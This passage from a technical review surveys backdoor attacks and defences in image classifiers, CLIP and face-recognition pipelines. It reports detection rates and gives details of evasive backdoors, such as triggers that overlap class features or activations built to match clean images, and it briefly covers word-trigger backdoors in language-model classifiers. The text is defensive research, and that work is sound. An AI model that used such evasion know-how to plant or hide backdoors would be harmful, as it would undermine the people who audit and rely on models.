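| Patch, traffic signs, seven source classes | 90% | 92% | 70% | 92% |
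| The same, mixed-label | 44% | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| Patch, TinyImageNet, seven source classes | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| The same, mixed-label | 84% | 100% | 60% | 66% |

The MMBD results are good evidence that class features interfere with detection. On CIFAR-10, adding CSO raised detection of the patch from 66% to 96% and also reduced false alarms, whereas a looser threshold would have increased both detections and false alarms. The weaker results with a single shared mask also suggest that the improvement comes partly from suppressing the right class's features, not only from adding a penalty.

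But this interference occurs on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and these results don't show that it grows with image size. CSO raised MMBD's rate of correct verdicts on clean models by ten percentage points on each of the three datasets. That is only five scans per dataset, though, and the gain could come from a single model. The range from 32 to 64 pixels is also too narrow to say much about 224-pixel images.

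Neural Cleanse cleared only 10% of clean TinyImageNet models, but class features may not be the main reason. Much of the difference between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet could come from the number of classes. If mask norms were normally distributed, each class would have a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. A clean model would then have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm with ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, and about a 60% chance with 40, as in TinyImageNet. The actual rates were 28% and 90%. This calculation is rough, since it predicts 63% for the 43 traffic signs, where the actual rate was 38%.

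MMBD's test allows for the number of classes and should flag only about 5% of clean models, but it flagged between 14% and 24%. Unusually strong features in some classes would explain the excess, though a poorly fitting distribution could too. With CSO, the rate fell to between 4% and 14%.

Even with CSO, Neural Cleanse gave false alarms in 72% of its scans of clean TinyImageNet models. Without CSO, it found every ordinary patch backdoor on that dataset and 84% of the mixed-label ones, so whatever caused the false alarms seldom stopped it from finding the real target.

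Having more classes didn't necessarily cause trouble for MMBD. In their original tests, Wang, Xiang and colleagues scanned 30 clean models trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and got no false alarms. For the three kinds of attack they reported with this result, they detected 90% to 100% of the backdoored models. They used more poison than Yang and colleagues, so the detection rates are hard to compare, but this doesn't affect the result on clean models.

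CSO also helped on a VGG-16, the network Sun and colleagues used for faces. On CIFAR-10 images, it raised MMBD's detection of the patch from 68% to 92%, and of the mixed-label version from 0% to 36%.

### How much poison the model saw

Some of the low detection rates are due more to the small amount of poison than to the method. The Bpp backdoor's trigger is a subtle reduction in the number of colours. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images contained this trigger, MMBD detected none of the backdoors and MMBD with CSO detected 36%. When 10% contained it, MMBD detected 66% and MMBD with CSO detected 88%.

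Other methods have the same difficulty. The UNICORN paper reported 95% detection of patch backdoors with 5% of the training images poisoned, while Yang and colleagues measured 54% with 0.1% poisoned. This fits Yang and colleagues' account, in which a weak trigger has to compete with strong class features. Two studies can therefore disagree about a defence simply because one poisoned fifty times the proportion of images.

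### Backdoors that misfire less

Backdoors meant for one source class often work on others by accident. The ordinary CIFAR-10 patch in the table caused the model to classify 54% of images from unintended classes as the target, compared with 25% for its mixed-label version. This probably explains why Neural Cleanse detected the ordinary version 94% of the time but the mixed-label version only 48% of the time. Tang and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse starts to detect a trigger once the trigger works on about half of all images.

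CSO helps with mixed-label backdoors but doesn't solve the problem. As the misfire rate fell from 54% to 12% across a series of CIFAR-10 models, the share of backdoors that MMBD with CSO detected fell from 96% to 46%. The attack success rate on the intended source class stayed close to 90% throughout.

One reason may be that CSO penalizes only the target's features. If a backdoor makes the model classify only B as A, the search may need to produce some of B's features together with the trigger. CSO allows this as long as those features don't resemble A's. If A and B look alike, the penalty could discourage the combination that activates the backdoor.

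### Measuring the overlap

The linear argument works best when the trigger has little in common with the target class's features. Yang and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by using the penalty's rectified cosine to measure how closely triggered images from other classes resemble the target class at the last convolutional layer. For comparison, the table also shows how closely ordinary images from those classes resemble the target class, and how closely the target's own images resemble one another.

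| Trigger | Source images without trigger | Triggered images | Target's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Single pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Partly transparent patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Trigger on images that keep their correct labels (LC) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
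| Pattern that depends on the image (IAD) | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Reduced colours (Bpp) | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Six of the eight triggers left the images' resemblance to the target about the same or lowered it. The model output "A" even though the image didn't produce activations like A's, which is the situation CSO needs. The other two triggers moved the images much closer to the target, so the claim that triggers correlate only weakly with class features doesn't hold for every backdoor.

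However, overlap alone doesn't predict detection well. When these backdoors worked on all classes, MMBD with CSO detected only 36% of the Bpp models in the main test but 84% of the IAD models, whose overlap is nearly as high. It also detected 88% of the Bpp models with more poison.

Yang and colleagues then created overlap deliberately by using pieces of a dog's face as triggers for the class "dog". With the faintest version, the overlap was 0.40 and MMBD with CSO always found the target. With the strongest, the overlap was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.67 between real dogs, and the detection rate was still 90%.

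The 90% is compatible with the linear example, in which a trigger made wholly of the target's features disappears. A vector that has a cosine of 0.64 with some direction still has 77% of its length at right angles to it, which leaves plenty for the search to find. The pieces also came from a single picture, and the model may have learned details of that face that dogs in general don't share. Repeating the test with other target classes would be useful.

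CSO did worse against a backdoor designed to make the activations of triggered and clean images indistinguishable. MMBD detected none of the ten CIFAR-10 models with this backdoor, and adding CSO raised detection to 40%. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended CSO to language models used as classifiers. The better of its two versions detected the backdoor in all ten models when the trigger was "magnificent", but in none when it was "fabulous magnificent", two words typical of the target class "positive".

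Disguising a trigger in this way can make the model less accurate on clean images. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested FeatureRE on CIFAR-10 models trained so that the backdoor's activations would no longer be at right angles to the others. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but the models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%. They argue that a successful backdoor will normally keep its activations separate, because mixing them with ordinary features harms either the backdoor or ordinary classification. However, a buyer might not notice a seven-point drop in accuracy.

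### What might change with faces

Yang and colleagues didn't test faces, models with more than 43 classes or images larger than 64 by 64 pixels. The closest high-resolution evidence comes from FeatureRE, which relies on a similar separation of activations. On 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet images with 200 classes, it correctly classified nine of ten models, five of them backdoored. This is encouraging, but the test was very small and the classes were objects, not faces.

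Faces share more features than the classes in these tests do. Yang and colleagues attribute some of the overlap between CIFAR-10 classes to common parts, since dogs, cats, horses and frogs all have eyes and legs. In a face model, every class has eyes, a nose and a mouth in roughly the same places. When Neural Cleanse pastes a pattern onto B's photograph, the penalty covers the whole altered photograph, so B's face may raise the penalty simply by resembling A's. The class-specific mask should reduce this effect by concentrating on what identifies A, but nobody has measured how well it works on faces.

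Objects that people often wear pose a more specific problem. If A wears glasses in most photographs, glasses become one of A's ordinary features and CSO will penalise them. A backdoor that uses sunglasses to impersonate A may then lose much of the signal needed to detect it. The same sunglasses would be easier to detect if the target never wore glasses. Wenger and colleagues' volunteers included both glasses wearers and people who never wear them, so even their small dataset would allow this comparison.

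The defender also needs clean photographs of everyone the model recognises. On CIFAR-10, ten images per class were enough, and five worked almost as well. With only one, the share of clean models correctly identified as clean fell from 96% to 70%. Mislabelled images were less of a problem. The method still detected the patch backdoor 90% of the time when 30% of the clean set had the wrong labels.

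CSO still searches class by class and adds a mask for each class, so the computation it needs grows with the number of people. MMBD is a faster starting point than Neural Cleanse. In Wang, Xiang and colleagues' tests on TinyImageNet, MMBD took about 8 minutes per model, compared with about 3 hours for Neural Cleanse. Yang and colleagues found that CSO increased running time only modestly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

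## Defences tested on ImageNet and vision transformers

Researchers have tested few backdoor defences on models that classify full-size photographs into 1,000 classes. For their 2025 review of 183 papers, Abad and colleagues ran 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Most of the defences failed on ImageNet-1K, as would be expected if large images and many classes make defences confuse class features with triggers. However, the reasons for failure often had little to do with class features.

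Abad and colleagues used five attacks in their experiments. BadNets adds a small patch to an image, Blended lays a faint picture over the whole image, and WaNet warps it. AdvDoor uses one adversarial pattern for all images, and Narcissus poisons images without changing their labels. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training set, or left it clean. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The 2,798 runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing.

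On ImageNet, only three attacks were strong enough to test the defences, because AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a defence. BadNets succeeded 80% to 83% of the time, Blended 85% to 91% and WaNet 48% to 68%.

### Ten defences on ImageNet

Ten defences produced ImageNet results. The table gives averages over networks and attacks, and the ranges cover the different poisoning rates.

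| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100 accuracy, no attack | ImageNet accuracy, no attack | ImageNet accuracy, attacked | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | Picks out clean training images | 12.6% | 70.9% | 71% | 0.1–1.4% |
| BadExpert | Flags triggered inputs | 82.4% | 78.7% | 77% | 57–69% |
| CBD | Alters training to block the backdoor | 44.1% | 31.2% | 30–33% | 1–59% |
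| Scale-Up | Flags triggered inputs | 62.4% | 20.2% | 17–20% | 79–100% |
| Spectral Signatures | Removes outlying training images | 69.1% | 0.1% | 14–16% | 84–98% |
| Trap and Replace | Traps the backdoor in one part of the network and replaces that part | 55.3% | 14.7% | 12–15% | 2–12% |
| I-BAU | Retrains against adversarial changes | 39.6% | 1.2% | 1–2% | 0.1–4% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Unlearns the images learned fastest | 79.9% | 69.7% | 0.1–0.2% | 0–100% |
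| Neural Attention Distillation | Corrects the model with a clean teacher | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 43–50% |
| Reback | Alters training | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50–57% |

Only Meta-Sift both stopped the attacks and kept the models accurate, and it did so on all four networks. The models were 71% accurate with it, about the same as with no defence. BadExpert kept accuracy high but left the backdoor active, while most of the other defences badly damaged the model.

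Meta-Sift did much worse on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was below 13% and attack success rose as high as 68%. Large images and many classes can't explain this, because the defence worked only on the larger task. The difference may come from the starting weights. A small clean subset is too little to train a network from scratch, but it may be enough to adjust a network that already recognises ImageNet classes, and the adjusted network would never be trained on the trigger. At least some models probably started from pretrained weights, since the undefended vision transformer reached 91% on CIFAR-100, which would be very hard from scratch with 50,000 small images.

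### Separating the causes of failure

Running time is the easiest cause to identify. Three more defences, Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB, did not finish within ten hours, and some ImageNet runs failed after using over 300 gigabytes of memory. PDB had been among the best defences on the smaller datasets, but it is missing from the table, so we cannot tell from these results how it handles class features.

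The results without an attack help to explain several other failures. Neural Attention Distillation reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1% even when nobody had planted a trigger, so a hidden trigger can't be the cause. Some defences can mistake class features for a trigger in a clean model, but this one doesn't look for triggers. A model that gives the same answer for every image would score 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The odd attack success rates fit this too. For example, seven runs would average 43% if three scored 100% and four scored 0%. A numerical failure during retraining therefore seems more likely than any confusion of features.

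Anti-Backdoor Learning shows the opposite pattern. It barely reduced accuracy when the training data was clean, but destroyed it once 0.5% of the images were poisoned. It may have confused ordinary features with the trigger and unlearned both, but an unlearning step that was too strong for ImageNet would have the same effect.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they say this probably underestimated several of them. Without tuned runs for comparison, we can't tell how many of the failures better settings would fix. Abad and colleagues also measured how much the attack success rate under each defence varied between datasets. Trap and Replace and I-BAU were among the most consistent, but on ImageNet this was partly because they had ruined the models.

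A large number of classes can defeat Spectral Signatures even when the overlap between features stays the same. The method assumes that poisoned images are a minority of the class they are added to. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so poisoning 0.5% of the whole set and giving those images one target label adds about 6,400 images to that class, five times the number of real ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, the same rate adds only 250, and the method did somewhat better there at 0.5% than at higher rates.

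The review varied the architecture separately. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. On ImageNet, however, only Meta-Sift gave good results on any of the four networks, so the transformer design can't be the main reason for the failures.

Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN only on the smaller datasets, so their review doesn't show whether trigger inversion confuses class features with triggers on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, all three defences generally detected BadNets and AdvDoor but missed Narcissus, whose trigger they describe as "semantically integrated" with the image. This is the review's closest result to the confusion Sun and colleagues describe, but the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

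### How many clean images a defence needs

A shortage of clean images is another possible cause, but the review didn't vary their number. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did, using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called representations, and matches the closest ones. CLIP can classify ImageNet images when given the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

GARD searches for two changes to clean images that move their representations as far as possible. One is a faint pattern over the whole image and the other is a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. GARD then retrains the model to give the altered images the same representations as the originals. It doesn't need to identify the target class or reconstruct the trigger.

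| Clean images per class | Attack success after repair, patch trigger | Attack success after repair, whole-image trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The model, image size and number of classes stayed the same, so having too few clean images can be enough to make a defence fail. Fewer images may also have meant fewer training steps, which would explain part of the effect.

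The defence didn't need pictures of the target class. When Wang, Cai and colleagues removed all 20 of them, the patch trigger's success rate after repair was 0.03%. But the images had to be clean. Adding one triggered image with the target's label to the 20,000 clean ones raised attack success to 19%, and adding two raised it to 69%.

### Removing one direction from a vision transformer

If large models mixed triggers thoroughly with class features, removing a trigger should damage ordinary recognition. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/16 models by removing the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations. Let $\hat r$ be this direction scaled to length 1. They changed every weight matrix $W$ that adds information to the model's running activations:

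$$W_{\text{new}} = W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W.$$

For example, if $\hat r=(0,1)$, a layer that would have added $(3,4)$ now adds $(3,0)$. The average attack success rate fell to 0.3% on CIFAR-10, 1.3% on TinyImageNet and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Only the Blended attack on CIFAR-100 still succeeded more than 5% of the time. Average clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%.

This suggests that the models kept triggers fairly separate from everything else, as feature-splitting defences such as CSO require. But the average accuracy could hide damage to the target class. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and the target class makes up only 1% of the test images, so even losing it completely would lower accuracy by less than one point. CIFAR-10 is better evidence because accuracy there fell by 1.5 points, so even if the whole loss fell on the target class, the model would still recognise most of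 its images.

However, the images were at most 64 by 64 pixels. Karayalçin and colleagues got similar results on two other transformer designs, which they had fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The separation could therefore come from fine-tuning rather than the model's size or design.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

The best evidence for this is a comparison by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They plotted the activations of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with BadNets. The poisoned images lay in a fairly isolated region in the network pretrained on ImageNet, but were mixed with the clean images in the network that started from random weights. Zhu and colleagues conclude that when an attacker fine-tunes a clean model, ordinary and backdoor knowledge are "naturally decoupled from the start".

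A likely reason is that a pretrained model already has features for ordinary objects, so it can fit the poisoned images by learning a response to the trigger without changing those features. A network trained from scratch learns the trigger and the classes together, so it may use some of the same units for both. However, the only evidence is a two-dimensional plot for one trigger, and such plots can make groups look more or less separate than they are.

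Their defence, Trapping and Removing, gives the backdoor an easier place to form. During training, a small extra branch runs alongside the main network, and the defender deletes it afterwards. The model's output combines the class probabilities $P_o$ of the main network and $P_h$ of the extra branch:

$$P=w_oP_o+w_hP_h, \qquad w_o=\frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)}, \qquad w_h=1-w_o.$$

Here $E$ is the entropy, which is high when a branch's prediction is uncertain. If the main network's entropy is 1.8 and the extra branch's is 0.2, the main network gets a weight of 0.9. The main network can then learn easy clean images that the extra branch learned first. Other terms in the loss push the two branches towards different predictions, to keep the main network from also learning the backdoor.

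Zhu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-1K with three sizes of vision transformer, all fine-tuned on poisoned data. With 10% of the images poisoned, the defence cut attack success from at least 97% to below 1% at every size, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. With 1% poisoned, only the largest transformer learned the backdoor, and the defence cut attack success from 97% to 1.3%. So the defence could still separate this trigger with 1,000 classes and a larger model.

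Zhu and colleagues also say that fine-tuning makes the size of the extra branch unimportant. On the largest transformer, a one-block branch reduced attack success to 2.7%. On small convolutional networks trained from scratch, a two-block branch stopped WaNet, but branches of one or three blocks left attack success above 80%. But the transformer test used BadNets, which the defence also stopped at every branch size on the networks trained from scratch. The difference could therefore come from the trigger rather than from how the networks were trained.

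Having more classes didn't make the separation harder in their tests. The extra branch learned the backdoor faster on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a shared trigger stands out more among many different classes. Similar classes were more of a problem. On traffic signs, one of the terms separating the branches needed twice its CIFAR-10 weight before the defence worked. This is modest evidence that class features interfere, and it also shows that a good defence can fail with settings from another dataset.

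How much the attacker controls also depends on who trains the model. Zhu and colleagues designed poisoned images to produce activations like those of clean images, and the attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence. When the defender trained a new network on the same images with Trapping and Removing, it succeeded only 1.9% of the time. An attacker who supplies only data can't force the defender's network to keep that resemblance, but one who trains the whole model can build it in, as Tang and colleagues showed. The buyer of the finished model then has to deal with it, whatever the model's size.

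Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that triggers are separate from class features either. Wenger and colleagues fine-tuned sunglasses backdoors into pretrained face networks, which may already have had features for glasses. A coloured square may be easier to separate because the model doesn't already use it to recognise faces.

Zhu and colleagues compared starting weights on only one network, and compared model sizes only under fine-tuning. Training small and large face models from each type of starting weights, with the same trigger, would show whether starting weights or model size matters more.

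### Trigger inversion on CLIP

*CLIP-Inspector* describes a search for triggers in CLIP models that a supplier has adapted to a customer's task. The supplier leaves CLIP's image and text networks unchanged and trains a small network that adjusts the text prompt to each picture, and the backdoor can sit entirely in this small network. For each class $c$, the defender looks for a faint change $\delta$ that works on a set $D$ of unrelated images:

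$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne c}l_k(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\frac{4}{255}.$$

The score $l_k$ measures how well the image matches the text for class $k$. The margin is the candidate class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so scores of 0.25 and 0.30 give a margin of −0.05. The goal of the search is to raise the margin above zero. Because only the highest-scoring other class counts, the search should work with any number of classes. In tests with one attack, triggers found this way succeeded 91% of the time on the backdoored class, compared with 81% for those found with the usual cross-entropy loss. MMBD uses a similar margin but starts from noise images.

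The method classified 47 of 50 models correctly, 40 of them backdoored. Its AUC was 0.973, while Neural Cleanse's was 0.495, no better than guessing. The triggers were mostly faint or spread over the whole image, so Neural Cleanse's bias towards small masks probably explains much of its failure.

The defender searched at most 50 candidate labels, and the true target was always among them, so the tests don't establish that the number of classes is irrelevant. The search took less than an hour on a powerful graphics card, but as with Neural Cleanse, the time grows with the number of labels, so 1,000 would take about 20 hours.

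The three errors are closer to true feature confusion, because they occurred on datasets whose classes the models had trouble telling apart. The method raised a false alarm on the aircraft dataset and missed one backdoor each on the texture and satellite-image datasets. The satellite-image dataset has only ten classes, though, which also makes an outlier harder to judge.

The recovered patterns were useful for repair, and this test had a proper control. Retraining with the pattern for the correct class cut average attack success from 84% to 6%. Attack success was still 47% after retraining with a pattern for the wrong class, and 65% after retraining on clean images alone.

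Wang, Cai and colleagues show that the InverTune defence can identify the wrong target class. InverTune adds an optimised patch to images, takes the class the model then predicts most often as the backdoor's target, and reconstructs a trigger for that class. On a CLIP model with a small local trigger and "banana" as its target, the patch made the model classify 76% of images as "banana", so InverTune identified the target correctly. When the researchers replaced the local trigger with a pattern over the whole image and kept the same target, the patch made the model classify 73% of images as "screen".

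When InverTune wrongly identified "screen" as the target, its repair left attack success at 72.6%. When the researchers supplied the correct target, "banana", attack success fell to 3.5% with the same clean accuracy. Both tests used the same model size and number of classes, so the wrong answer came from using a local patch to look for a global trigger. A square patch may also be easy to turn into something like a screen. If so, InverTune found a class feature, but only because its patch couldn't reproduce the planted trigger.

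The optimised patch doesn't have to match the trigger closely. In another test, the planted trigger was a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the corner, and Wang, Cai and colleagues optimised a 32-by-32 patch in the centre without aiming at any class. The backdoor's target still gained the most probability of all 1,000 classes, though only 3.4 percentage points more than with a random patch. When the trigger was spread over the whole image, the patch had almost no effect, but a faint global pattern raised the target's probability by 31 points more than a random pattern did.

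## Open-set face recognition, where there is no list of classes to search

Most deployed face recognition is open-set and has no fixed list of labels, so the model has no output for "person A" that a trigger search could target. A defender searching a CLIP model for triggers at least has a list of labels to try.

### From a photograph to a decision

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, from identification, which compares one photograph with many. Both usually follow the same steps. In the systems that Le Roux and colleagues studied, one network finds the face and marks points such as the eyes. The software then rotates and scales the picture to put the eyes in a standard position. A second network, the antispoofer, checks that a live person,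 not a printed photograph, is in front of the camera. A third, the feature extractor, turns the face into a vector of 512 numbers called an embedding.

The system declares a match if the cosine similarity of two embeddings reaches a threshold $\delta$:

$$\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}\;\ge\;\delta.$$

If embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

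Suppose an operator sets the threshold at 0.6 and tests 1,000 same-person pairs of photographs and 100,000 different-person pairs. If 30 of the same-person pairs score below 0.6, the false non-match rate is 3%. If 100 of the different-person pairs score 0.6 or higher, the false match rate is 0.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 might cut the false matches to 10 but raise the false non-matches to 80, so judging the system requires both rates. A false match rate of 0.1% is more of a problem in identification, where a stranger compared with 5,000 enrolled people would match about five of them.

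### What happens to the target class

The extractor does have classes during training. Le Roux and colleagues describe a temporary final layer with one weight vector for each person in the training data. Training moves each photograph's embedding towards the right person's vector and away from the others. The finished system doesn't need this layer, and the people who later enrol may not be in the training data.

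Neural Cleanse, MMBD and CSO all need a score for each class, which the finished extractor doesn't give. The accessory search of Raj and colleagues has the same problem, because it runs once for every output label. Getting the missing layer that computes these scores from the supplier would help only a little. One extractor discussed below was apparently trained on about 600,000 people, and searching them all would take more than three months at the speed Neural Cleanse reached on YouTube Face.

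"Target" also has several meanings here. A backdoor may give one person an embedding close to a chosen victim's when that person wears the trigger. Or it may send everyone who wears the trigger to the same region of the embedding space, whether or not any enrolled person is there. That becomes useful to an attacker once an accomplice has enrolled wearing the trigger, because anyone else wearing it will then match the accomplice. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes a third kind, in which one face matches any enrolled user. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on a network that compares pairs of faces, but Le Roux and colleagues never got above 15.2% with a similar aim on modern extractors.

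In open-set recognition, "source features" are whatever the extractor uses to tell any two people apart, including people it has never seen, rather than the features of a class. A defender could treat each enrolled person's embedding as a class and search for a pattern that moves everyone's embeddings towards it. But this search would miss a trigger that moves embeddings to a region with no enrolled person.

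This affects the buyer of a finished extractor more than the company that trains one, because the company has training photographs labelled by name and can still run methods such as SCAn on them.

### Backdoors learned on small classifiers

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoors which work well in closed-set classifiers do badly in open-set recognition. They planted the backdoors while training networks to tell 5 to 100 people apart, then used the networks' embeddings to compare faces. The table gives false non-match rates on Labeled Faces in the Wild at a false match rate of 0.1%, with a hat as the trigger. For triggered faces, a non-match means the hat failed to make the wearer match the target.

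| Network | Clean faces, 5 people in training | Clean faces, 100 people | Triggered faces, 5 people | Triggered faces, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 92.7% | 44.6% | 89.5% | 71.6% |
| ArcFace | 97.9% | 41.0% | 72.8% | 26.4% |
| MagFace | 97.8% | 53.8% | 98.8% | 86.3% |
| QMagFace | 98.6% | 63.3% | 92.5% | 60.7% |

A system that fails to recognise 40% of its users is too inaccurate to deploy. These errors probably occur because telling five people apart is too easy a task. Hair colour and a beard might be enough, so the network can lose distinctions it would need to tell strangers apart. The errors fall as the number of people rises, which fits this explanation.

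Wang and colleagues' PubFig classifier covers 65 people and Sun and colleagues' covers 83, both within the range of this experiment. Their high clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that they learned the kind of features a deployed extractor uses. If a beard is enough to identify someone among 83 people, a defence may find a small natural trigger that wouldn't work in a model trained on thousands. But thousands of people also include more lookalikes, so it is hard to say whether defences would confuse triggers with class features more or less in a real system.

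Open-set extractors can still be backdoored. Le Roux and colleagues planted backdoors in extractors trained on a large face dataset, and most of these extractors kept normal error rates on clean faces. For example, at a false match rate of 0.1%, MobileFaceNet's false non-match rate on clean faces was 7.3% without a backdoor and 8.5% with one triggered by a small patch. The patch made different people match 100% of the time on all seven validation datasets. The high errors that Voth and colleagues found therefore probably come from the narrow classification task rather than from backdoors themselves.

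The bachelor's thesis *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023) concluded that defences built on closed-set attacks don't apply in the real world. That goes further than the evidence, since a defence can work on models its designers never tried, but there was little evidence that these defences work on open-set models. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza et al., 2024) compared ten earlier detection methods and found that none had an open-set evaluation.

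### Patterns that make strangers match

Le Roux and colleagues also tested whether triggers survive the whole pipeline. They calculated the survival rate by multiplying the share of triggered faces that the detector finds, the share of these that the antispoofer accepts, and the share of the remaining pairs of different people that the extractor matches. For a small patch and a backdoored MobileFaceNet, the rate was 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or about 20%. The backdoored extractor matched nearly all the pairs that reached it, but the antispoofer rejected about four out of five detected faces with the patch.

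Across the attacks on this pipeline, survival ranged from 0.2% to 93.4%. The highest figure came from a backdoor in the face detector, which misplaced the eyes and mouth so the software misaligned the face. The extractor had no backdoor, yet it matched 98.3% of the pairs of different people that reached it. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the later networks had not been trained on such distorted faces. A defence that inspected only the extractor would miss this backdoor, however well it separated triggers from class features.

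Existing defences don't always suit the other parts of the pipeline either. The antispoofer is a classifier with two classes, live and fake, and Le Roux and colleagues recommend defences from the classification literature for it. But Neural Cleanse's outlier test can't work with two classes. Two different mask norms are always equally far from their median, so both get an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and neither can reach the threshold of 2.

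The table compares how often clean and backdoored MobileFaceNet extractors in their results matched two different people when both faces had the same pattern.

| Pattern | Clean extractor | Extractor backdoored with this kind of pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch in the corner of the face | 2.9% | 97.8% |
| Glasses over the eyes | 62.5% | not tested |
| Wave over the whole face | 89.6% | 95.3% |
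| Mask pattern optimised on other clean extractors | 97.1% | 97.9% |

The patch works only because of the backdoor. The wave and the mask work almost as well without one, and glasses alone made most pairs of strangers match. The clean figures for the patch, glasses and wave come from pictures of fake faces, such as printed photographs, and this may have raised some of the figures. But the low figure for the patch shows that fake faces don't match one another by default.

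This is probably the most direct evidence in an open-set system that a trigger's effect can be hard to tell from the loss of ordinary facial features. Sunglasses hide the eyes, which the extractor would otherwise use to tell people apart, and give two faces wearing the same pair something in common. A match between two strangers in the same sunglasses therefore doesn't by itself show that the extractor has a backdoor.

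It also suggests a problem for trigger inversion. Without classes, a defender could search for any pattern that gives different people similar embeddings. But the mask result shows that such patterns exist for clean extractors, so finding one wouldn't show that an extractor has a backdoor. Size might still help distinguish triggers from these patterns, because the planted patch covered only about 2% of the aligned face and the mask was much larger. Neural Cleanse compares pattern sizes across classes, but here the defender would have to compare the pattern's size with those found for other, trusted extractors.

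Whether an attempt survives the pipeline also depends on physical conditions. Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note as a trigger with ten volunteers. About 70% of attempts survived when both photographs were taken on the same day, but only about 20% did when they were taken on different days.

### Comparing two extractors

Unnervik and colleagues avoid searching for a trigger at all. They give each photograph to two extractors and check whether the results agree. Two extractors give the same face different embeddings, so a single linear layer first translates one model's embedding $e_{\text{prb}}$ into the other model's space:

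$$e_{\text{trs}} = W e_{\text{prb}} + c.$$

The system then computes the cosine similarity between $e_{\text{trs}}$ and the second model's own embedding. If a trigger makes one model produce an embedding like the victim's while the other still produces one like the wearer's, the similarity should be low. Training the translation takes seconds and needs only about 13,000 unlabelled face photographs.

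The tests used backdoors in which one person impersonates one other. The triggers were a large checkerboard on the cheek and a small square in the middle of the face. The backdoored models were FaceNets trained on about 10,000 people. The other design, InsightFace, was apparently trained on 600,000. The table gives the share of triggered photographs that the method missed when the threshold flagged 1% or 5% of clean validation photographs. Ranges cover the results for translation in either direction.

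| Pair of models | Large trigger, 1% | Large trigger, 5% | Small trigger, 1% | Small trigger, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet and clean FaceNet | 0.6–1.5% | 0% | 11–13% | 4.2–4.4% |
| Backdoored FaceNet and InsightFace | 37–49% | 1.9–13% | 32–33% | 4.9–6.6% |
| Two backdoored FaceNets | 31% | 2.0% | 12% | 3.6% |

The 5% threshold works well, but at a border crossing with 10,000 honest travellers a day it would raise about 500 false alarms. The method does much better when both models have the same design, probably because the translation between them is more accurate. However, two models from the same source are more likely to share a backdoor.

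Le Roux and colleagues say that the method needs at least one model known to be clean. Unnervik and colleagues disagree, and the last row of their table supports them, as long as the two backdoors differ. If both models had the same backdoor, they would agree on the wrong person. Two models could share a backdoor if their suppliers trained on the same poisoned dataset.

Model pairing relies on two models having learned much the same about faces but not the same backdoor. It doesn't separate triggers from identity features, and covering part of the face could also make clean models disagree. At the 5% threshold, pairs of clean models flagged 27% to 31% of photographs with the large trigger and 13% to 29% of those with the small one. The photographs themselves may explain some of these flags, because the triggered ones came from a different dataset than the one used to set the threshold.

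The backdoored models give some evidence of entanglement. The small trigger had an average attack success rate of only 39%, compared with 99% for the large one, and the rate varied greatly from model to model. Unnervik and colleagues explain that the network has to give very different embeddings to almost identical pictures of the same person. In one model where the backdoor worked fairly well, the embeddings of the impostor's photographs without the trigger had also shifted, so the network had not kept the backdoor fully separate from that person's own features.

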